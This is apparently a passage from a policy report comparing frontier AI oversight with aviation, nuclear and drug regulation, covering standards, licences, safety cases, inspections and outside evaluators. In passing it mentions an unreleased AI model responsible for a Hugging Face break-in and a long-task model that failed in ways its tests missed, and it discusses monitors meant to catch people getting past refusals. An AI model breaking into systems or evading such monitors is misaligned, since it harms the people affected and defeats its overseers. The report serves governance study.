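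| Task | Often missing from company frameworks | Often missing from the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Reasons for each threshold, and a link to the probability and severity of harm | A way to define the scope for a model with no single intended use |
| Finding dangers | A systematic search beyond a fixed list | Evidence that established techniques suit frontier AI |
| Analysing risk | A way to turn test scores into an estimate of risk | Early-warning tests that trigger fuller ones |
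| Involving outsiders | Clear rules for when and how far they take part | Outside testing of dangerous models |
| Keeping up to date | A commitment to make the system more effective at each revision | Revisions fast enough for AI |

Under ISO 14971, the medical device standard for risk management, a manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically checking how differences between the devices could affect the hazards. Meta used "comparable models" to choose its tests, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether Meta or other developers had checked the differences as carefully.

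The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under that definition, a developer could manage risks to its profits and reputation well and still neglect harm to people outside the company. ISO 14971 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which is a much better starting point for public safety. The European draft on AI risk management also excludes risks to the organisation itself and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

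### What a binding AI standard would require

A binding standard would need measurements that different testers could repeat. Two competent inspectors who examine the same weld by the same method should get similar results, but a model's score on a cyber test can change a lot with the tools, time and number of attempts it is given. A standard would have to specify all of these, and how to handle the model's refusals. It would also have to establish how the score relates to real attacks, which is harder.

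Governments and companies already agree on much of the procedure. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found the same four duties in each: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. Companies can do all four and still measure the same danger differently. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the levels in different frameworks, or even within one framework, corresponded to equal risks.

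A binding safety standard would also need a trusted author. Developers know the most but have a financial interest in the result. Formal standards committees include more groups, but people outside them may struggle to follow their work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how Europe's AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, doubts that technical standards can answer the legal and political questions that the AI Act leaves open.

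That doubt is a good reason to let engineers decide how to test a model, while a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable and whether the engineers' written standard is good enough. The NRC already makes this last judgment about the ASME code.

Finally, a law has to refer to the standard. The AI Act already extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models, but Europe has no standard to use it with. S.B. 53 mentions standards in general without making any of them a test of compliance.

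### Fixing methods too early

Many people worry that a binding standard would lock in immature methods. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC reviews its standards every three to twelve. RTCA replaced its 1992 software standard after 19 years. Anthropic, by comparison, went through nine versions of its AI risk policy in less than three years.

Rushing standards can make this worse. CEN and CENELEC said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if an earlier consultation went well. The committee would address comments from that consultation in the next version, so a known flaw could remain in the first published version, though work on the next one would begin immediately.

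In nuclear regulation, one required method stayed in place too long. In 1974 American regulators prescribed how to calculate whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work after a pipe broke. Analysts had to use set formulas and assume 20% more leftover heat than a 1971 draft standard predicted. Later research showed that these calculations were too pessimistic, but the NRC did not allow more realistic ones until 1988.

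That method at least erred on the side of safety, because the regulators had built in pessimistic assumptions. An outdated AI test could instead understate the danger. If a standard fixed the set of software tools that testers may give a model, and attackers later found better ones, the model could keep passing while becoming more dangerous.

How a standard becomes binding affects how much damage an outdated test can do. If a regulation names one edition of a test, the regulator has to amend the regulation to replace that edition. If the regulator instead accepts the test as one possible means of compliance, a developer can propose a better one, and the regulator can withdraw its acceptance when the test stops working. But the regulator would need enough expertise to judge the alternatives, or developers could use that flexibility to choose easier tests.

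Some requirements are much more mature than others. Rules on internal audit, record-keeping and who must approve a release don't depend on the latest testing method, so legislators could make them binding now. They could leave the tests to guidance that expires unless the regulator renews it. But management rules alone would let each developer decide what counts as dangerous.

Company frameworks can become outdated too, as OpenAI's had by the time Astra reached the Critical threshold.

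## Licences and certificates before operation

An outdated company framework would matter less if someone outside the company had to approve a product before it entered service. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, a company applies for permission, submits its evidence and waits for a decision. The regulator can refuse if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Certifying a new airliner

A manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers a design rather than a single aircraft.

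1. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on the list of airworthiness rules the design must meet, normally those in force on the day of the application. If the design has a feature the rules never anticipated, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
2. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that it meets each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
3. The manufacturer does the work and submits the results. FAA engineers, or the manufacturer's staff acting for the FAA, decide whether they show compliance.
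4. FAA pilots fly the aircraft. If it has a new type of turbine engine, it must also complete at least 300 hours of flying to show that it works reliably.
5. The manufacturer signs a statement that the design complies, and the FAA issues the certificate.

The factory needs a separate approval, and so does each aircraft it builds. The FAA says certification usually takes five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five for a changed version of an existing one. Nobody has a good figure for the cost of certification alone, because the manufacturer would run many of the same tests anyway to check that its aircraft works.

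A changed aircraft should in principle meet the current rules. But the older rules still apply to parts the change doesn't affect, and to other parts if meeting the current rules would be impractical or add little safety. This gives a manufacturer a strong reason to keep modifying an old design.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amended version of the 737. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

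False readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have required Boeing to meet the one-in-a-billion limit and ensure that no single fault could cause the failure. The lower rating depended on the assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the MAX, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but didn't report it to the agency.

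The FAA was also poorly placed to discover the problem on its own. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. During flight testing, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

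Boeing employees who did delegated work made decisions on behalf of a regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure.

The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself instead of delegating some of it. Flying had also become much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated this work, so delegation doesn't inevitably lead to disaster.

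Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and can fine a manufacturer that interferes with them. Manufacturers must disclose details of systems that can override the pilot or act without pilot input. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

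An AI regulator would face the same shortage of specialists, and many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for its developer. If the regulator delegated some findings to them, it would need to keep those that the whole safety argument depends on.

### Licensing a reactor

In the United States, a reactor developer can get a construction permit and later an operating licence, or apply for a combined licence. It can also have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certify a standard design in advance. The application for a plant includes an analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents, along with environmental, emergency and security plans. NRC staff question the applicant, a separate committee of experts reviews the safety case, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. The applicant bears the burden of proof. Under a combined licence, the NRC must also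 find that the finished plant meets agreed criteria before the operator may load fuel.

The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied to the NRC at the end of 2016 to certify a design. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the certification became final in early 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing the application, which ran to over 12,000 pages. That spending includes engineering it would have needed anyway. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour for its staff's time.

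### Approving drugs and devices

Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial, then wait 30 days. If the FDA doesn't object, the trial can begin. The FDA can order a "clinical hold" then or at any later time if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Under a full hold, the company can't give the drug to anyone in the trial until the FDA lifts the hold.

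Drug trials usually start with 20 to 100 people, continue with several hundred, and end with up to several thousand. The company then submits its data to the FDA for approval, and the FDA can inspect the factory and the hospitals where the trials took place. The application fee was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Developing a typical drug costs around $1 billion, including the cost of failed drugs and of capital.

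High-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, need a similar approval, supported by clinical evidence. Most medium-risk devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The 510(k) fee was about $26,000 in 2026, compared with $579,000 for a full approval.

Small differences can add up when each device only has to resemble an earlier one. DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip reached the US market through 510(k) without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after many implants failed early. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's equivalence claims back through 95 earlier devices. An AI developer that skips tests because a new model resembles the last one relies on the same kind of argument.

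| Product | What the applicant must show | Usual time for the regulator's decision | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New airliner | The design meets every applicable rule | 5–9 years, alongside development | Major changes need FAA approval |
| Reactor | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Several years in the past; the target is now 18 months | The operator can make a change alone only if it passes set tests, such as causing no more than a minimal rise in accident frequency |
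| New drug | It is safe for its intended use, with "substantial evidence" that it works | 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs, after years of trials | Major changes need approval first; minor ones go into an annual report |
| High-risk device | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | Target of 180 days, or 320 with an expert panel | Changes that affect safety or effectiveness need approval |

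### The cost of waiting

When a regulator delays a useful product, it harms the people the product would have helped. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, an unnecessary one-year delay means 10,000 preventable deaths. Those patients are hard to identify, whereas the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue. A regulator therefore has more reason to fear approving a bad product than delaying a good one.

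The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring drug companies to prove their products worked had cost patients more than it saved them. He found that the number of new drugs had fallen from over 40 a year to about 16.

Fewer new drugs need not mean fewer effective ones, however. When the FDA applied the new standard to older products, it found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. The law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug.

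Better evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. Delays had done great harm, but the law shortened them by paying for more reviewers, without lowering the standard of proof.

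The nuclear argument is harder to settle. Long reviews add interest costs and uncertainty to projects that already cost billions, and some developers may never apply. But Vogtle spent four years in licensing and more than eleven in construction, and cost over $30 billion. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of reactor containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise. Low productivity on building sites was another large cause.

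The US government has tried to speed up the NRC anyway. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut the agency's hourly fees for advanced reactors by more than half and required it to license efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and a companion order created a way for the Energy Department to authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. That December, the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. Its new licensing framework, Part 53, followed in 2026.

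The faster TerraPower review is good evidence that some earlier delay was avoidable, though only years of operation will show whether reviewers missed anything. Critics worry about the NRC's independence because Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

### Permission for AI in the United States

No US law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. Under the order's voluntary scheme, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no government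 certification. Mandatory rules for frontier models were still proposals in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the testing agreements with developers, focuses on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It can tell a developer what it found, but the developer can release the model anyway.

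Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks it is misleading to call the scheme "voluntary". In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June after the government had suspended access to Anthropic's models, he called the scheme licensing in practice. OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

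He expected the government to refuse every broad release until it had a standard. That looks too pessimistic now, since OpenAI began releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. But his complaint about the missing criteria is serious, because an aircraft maker can read the FAA's rules before it designs anything.

### China's filing requirement

Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required developers to file a security assessment before offering the public any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The developer carries out the assessment and files it with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which passes it to the national office. The procedure is formally a filing, but a developer can't lawfully launch until the authorities accept it, so it works much like a licence.

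A technical document from 2024, which China has since turned into a national standard, sets out what the assessment has to show:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

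By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. A government can therefore run a pre-release check with numerical pass marks for hundreds of AI services. But the standard mostly lists forbidden content, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Checking a sample of answers is much easier than finding out whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

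### The 2023 case for licences

The best-known proposal to license frontier models came in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argued that a licence can prevent harm that a fine would only punish afterwards. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers can't reliably stop misuse of a released model. Copies can also spread beyond anyone's control, so a regulator that waits for an accident may be unable to recall the model.

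The proposal supported licences only for the riskiest activities, and only if other regulation looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 might be an excessive burden. It also listed what a government would need first: agreed safety standards, reliable tests, and enough expert staff to avoid depending on the companies. None of the three was fully in place by late 2026, although models had become much more dangerous.

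Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who had commented on the draft, opposed licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) because he feared it would concentrate power in the few companies able to get a licence and the governments granting them. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggested subsidies to help smaller firms comply. Subsidies might cover the paperwork, but they wouldn't help researchers who want to publish a powerful model for anyone to download, because a licence that depends on monitoring users would still exclude them.

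Another objection, made by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, is that the law should cover large developers rather than individual models. A model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a rule written for the model alone soon becomes outdated. Aviation regulators license both airlines and aircraft designs. A developer's licence could cover security, staff and internal controls, which change slowly, and leave only the most dangerous new abilities for separate review.

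### A safety case as the application

An application for an AI licence would most likely take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. OpenAI is working towards making such arguments. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An operator can't run a platform there until the regulator accepts its safety case.

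A developer might start from the claim that releasing a certain model won't meaningfully help novices build a biological weapon. It could break this down as follows:

1. The model refuses almost all dangerous requests, as shown by the results of outsiders paid to defeat the refusals.
2. If someone does get past them, monitoring detects it before they can finish, as shown by tests with staged attacks.
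3. Thieves can't take the model and remove these protections, as shown by an inspection of the company's security.

The regulator would look for the weakest step. If it accepted the case, it could make each step a condition of the licence, so that switching off the monitoring would breach the licence. When the developer changed the model, both sides could see which steps still held and which needed new evidence. This approach suits AI better than a fixed list of tests, because a new kind of model may need a different argument.

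OpenAI's draft internal guidelines, published in September 2026, would require safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run starts or continues. The documentation should cover how the training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. According to 卜淑情's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the training team writes a "dissent report" looking for holes in the safety case, and the team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all the affected training.

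The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought fully implementing OpenAI's guidelines would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice, though perhaps still not far enough. The dissent report is a particularly good idea because a regulator could require a copy with the application. But only OpenAI's own leaders hold vetoes. The guidelines also cover only training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so internal use and release would each need a separate case.

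A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had set out to document that it was. An AI developer with a launch date faces a similar temptation. OpenAI accepts that its safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

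### Training, internal use or release

A licence is simplest to require at release, because release is public and exposes the most people to the model. But a licence required only at release would not have covered the model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which was unreleased. It also would not cover a model that is stolen before release, or one that a company uses internally to speed up its research and never sells.

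Internal use is therefore a better point for a first check, but that check may need to include more than tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited use. A regulator relying on the original tests would probably have approved the model too.

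Medicine gives permission in stages. Before 1962, American drug companies could distribute an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigation" with little oversight, and the company seeking to sell thalidomide sent it to more than 1,000 of them. The FDA now controls who takes a drug at each stage, and companies must report serious side effects. An AI regulator could likewise let a hundred employees use a model under close monitoring, then decide whether to allow thousands of users after seeing the results. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI already had an internal version of this for Astra, which had to pass an alignment test before wider use by staff.

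A licence to train a model is the hardest kind to design because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a training licence could depend on the developer's security, its record of incidents and an advance risk assessment. Their precedents include experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A lighter version could be modelled on the clinical hold. A developer would notify the regulator and begin training after 30 days unless the regulator objected. The regulator could stop the run later if intermediate versions of the model showed dangerous abilities.

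The trigger could also be a model's capability rather than an event. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports a proposal by OpenAI that developers show adequate safeguards before their models pass each in a series of agreed capability limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI left open where the limit should be and what would count as passing.

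### The standard of proof

A regulator might have to refuse every frontier model if developers had to prove their models safe beyond serious doubt, and might never be able to block one if it had to prove the model dangerous. Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests. A licensing system would have required Anthropic to restrict the model or find better evidence. Under Anthropic's own draft bill, the government would have to ask a federal judge to block a release and show a near-term risk of mass harm, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so an inconclusive result would favour release.

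The standard could rise with the stakes. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving a useless drug regulators should accept to serve patients best. It was about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and a little over 1% for prostate cancer, compared with the usual 2.5%. The figure is higher for pancreatic cancer because those patients have much less to lose from a useless drug and much more to gain from getting an effective one early.

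For AI, this would mean asking for modest evidence before 200 vetted security teams could use a model to fix software flaws, and much stronger evidence before anyone could download it, because a company can withdraw the teams' access but can't recall downloaded copies.

### Review time

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If a developer finished a new model every two months, a 30-day review would delay each release by a month. If the review took 12 months, as the FDA's does for a new drug, the regulator would be reviewing six of the developer's models at once, and the newest one on the market would be a year old.

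Most proposals have settled on about 30 days. A bill before Congress uses that period, as does the plan by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Thirty days may be enough to run prepared tests and check a safety case, but laboratory trials with novices take much longer. A regulator would have to start those trials during training, using early versions of the model.

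An AI regulator could avoid reviewing every update from scratch. Since 2024, the FDA's final guidance has let makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future changes with their original application. In the plan, they specify what they may change, how they will test the changes, and what results the changes must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval again. A language model's developer could use such a plan for routine updates, but not for a new model with much greater abilities, since nobody could have specified its tests in advance.

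The law must also say what happens if the regulator runs out of time. The bill before Congress, the American AI Security Act, gives the National Security Agency 30 days, which can be extended by another 30, and lets the developer go ahead if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but cutting the agency's budget would weaken the check.

American drug law once had the same default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When the thalidomide application arrived in 1960, Kelsey kept finding the evidence incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She held the drug back this way for more than a year, until doctors in Europe linked it to the birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

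## Inspections and audits

An approval covers a product as it was on the day of the decision. Reactors age and factories change suppliers, so regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine keep checking after approval. AI models also change, because developers keep retraining them.

### Resident inspectors at US reactors

The NRC stations inspectors, usually at least two, at every nuclear power plant in the United States. These resident inspectors walk around the plant, watch tests and repairs, and read maintenance records. Specialist teams also visit to inspect areas such as fire protection.

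Federal rules require the operator to give resident inspectors free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived or punish workers who take a safety concern to the NRC. Inspectors can stay at one plant for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they check. Operators pay for the system through fees to the NRC, but they can't choose their inspectors.

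If an inspector finds a fault, the NRC estimates how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage and gives the finding a colour based on that estimate.

| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | The operator fixes the fault, and the NRC checks a sample of such fixes |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of how the operator dealt with the cause |
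| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, in which the NRC looks for related faults itself |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | An inspection of the whole plant, overseen by senior NRC managers |

The NRC uses other criteria for areas such as emergency planning. An operator can contest a serious finding before it becomes final. The NRC can respond to several white findings in one area as it would to a yellow one, and it can keep a plant shut if the plant's performance becomes unacceptable. Operators therefore know in advance roughly what a bad finding will lead to.

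Even inspectors based at a plant can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion. Resident inspectors had known of warning signs, such as filters clogging with rust, but hadn't recognised what they meant, and the NRC's ratings of the plant hadn't indicated the danger.

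### Factory inspections and the PIP implants

The FDA inspects drug factories before it approves a product and then returns on a schedule based on risk. At the end of a visit, inspectors give the company a written list of the problems they saw, and the company normally replies within 15 working days. If the problems are serious and the reply is poor, the FDA can send a public warning letter, refuse to approve new products from the factory or block its exports to the United States. US law also bans the sale of drugs from a factory that refuses or delays an inspection.

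The FDA conducts about 12,000 inspections a year in the United States, mostly without notice, and about 3,000 abroad, where factories have often had weeks to prepare. In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would make more surprise visits abroad. It had found serious problems there more than twice as often as in the United States, despite the advance notice.

In Europe, private certifiers do much of the inspection and auditing for medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Surgeons around the world put PIP implants into roughly 400,000 women.

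TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling staff to hide the evidence. The certifier didn't test the finished implants or examine PIP's purchasing records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. Inspectors from the French regulator found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

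PIP deceived its certifier, so the certifier wasn't the main culprit. The certifier had also done roughly what the rules required. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act if they saw evidence of a breach. A new EU regulation that year required certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

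An AI assessor who sees only the documents, models and staff that the developer selects is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was. Even an honest developer could leave out records that would reveal a problem, because it may not know which ones they are.

### Experiments on auditors and inspectors

It is hard to tell from scandals alone how often auditors get things wrong, because nobody hears about the errors that go undiscovered. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured them. Large polluting factories there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a different arrangement and published the results in 2013. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

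- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so lack of skill wasn't the main problem. The factories under the new rules also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

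The experiment changed all these things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeated measurements. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

In a 2012 paper, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used a natural experiment in California, where the workplace safety agency had chosen some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have picked but didn't. They found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

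These inspectors could impose fines and order repairs. Inspections may do less when punishment is unlikely, as Duflo and her co-authors found in a later experiment in Gujarat. The regulator doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen factories, but compliance barely improved. Inspectors found many ordinary violations on the extra visits, but the regulator saved its heavy penalties for extreme ones.

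AI catastrophes are too rare to count, so nobody could repeat the Californian study with them. The method of repeating measurements would be easier to apply to AI. A second team could rerun a random sample of an assessor's tests, or plant known faults in a monitoring system to see whether the assessor finds them.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

For most AI assessments, the developer decides what the assessor can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, little information and little time. A test under these conditions can easily miss a dangerous ability, and readers of the result may not know how restricted the test was.

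The same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for describing how much confidence an audit deserves. They define such an audit as a rigorous check by outsiders, with deep access to non-public information, of a developer's claims and practices. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about one particular system.
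- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and covers risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** leaves still fewer of the company's claims unchecked and covers its systems and procedures more fully.
- **AAL-4** lets auditors rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and say the leading developers should reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically possible. TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP would have been far from the top of such a scale, because the certifier couldn't rule out that the company was deceiving it.

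Under the proposal, in addition to testing models, auditors would look at how a company uses its models internally, how well it protects them from theft, and how its managers make safety decisions. They would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when an assumption stopped being true. For example, if an auditor approved a model on the assumption that a certain monitor was running, the approval would end when the company switched the monitor off.

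Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could benefit from more demand for them. But the proposal would also constrain these organisations through disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before auditors take jobs at the companies they audit, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. The public radio network NPR reported that he promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

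Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic is also encouraging staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on misalignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

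METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can then say publicly that it disagrees with a removal and describe what kind of information is missing, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

These terms are much better than those Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

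So far only METR has these terms, the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic was also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic has therefore kept its pledge with one evaluator, and the rest of the programme is at an early stage.

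METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report, one on misalignment on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. The second caused concern about how close companies were to having AI build better AI with little human help, so METR was clearly willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. But it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so it is hard to say how much the new access contributed. The reviews also came out roughly two to three months after the report.

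Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident examiners at large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that banks have whole teams of examiners, while six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

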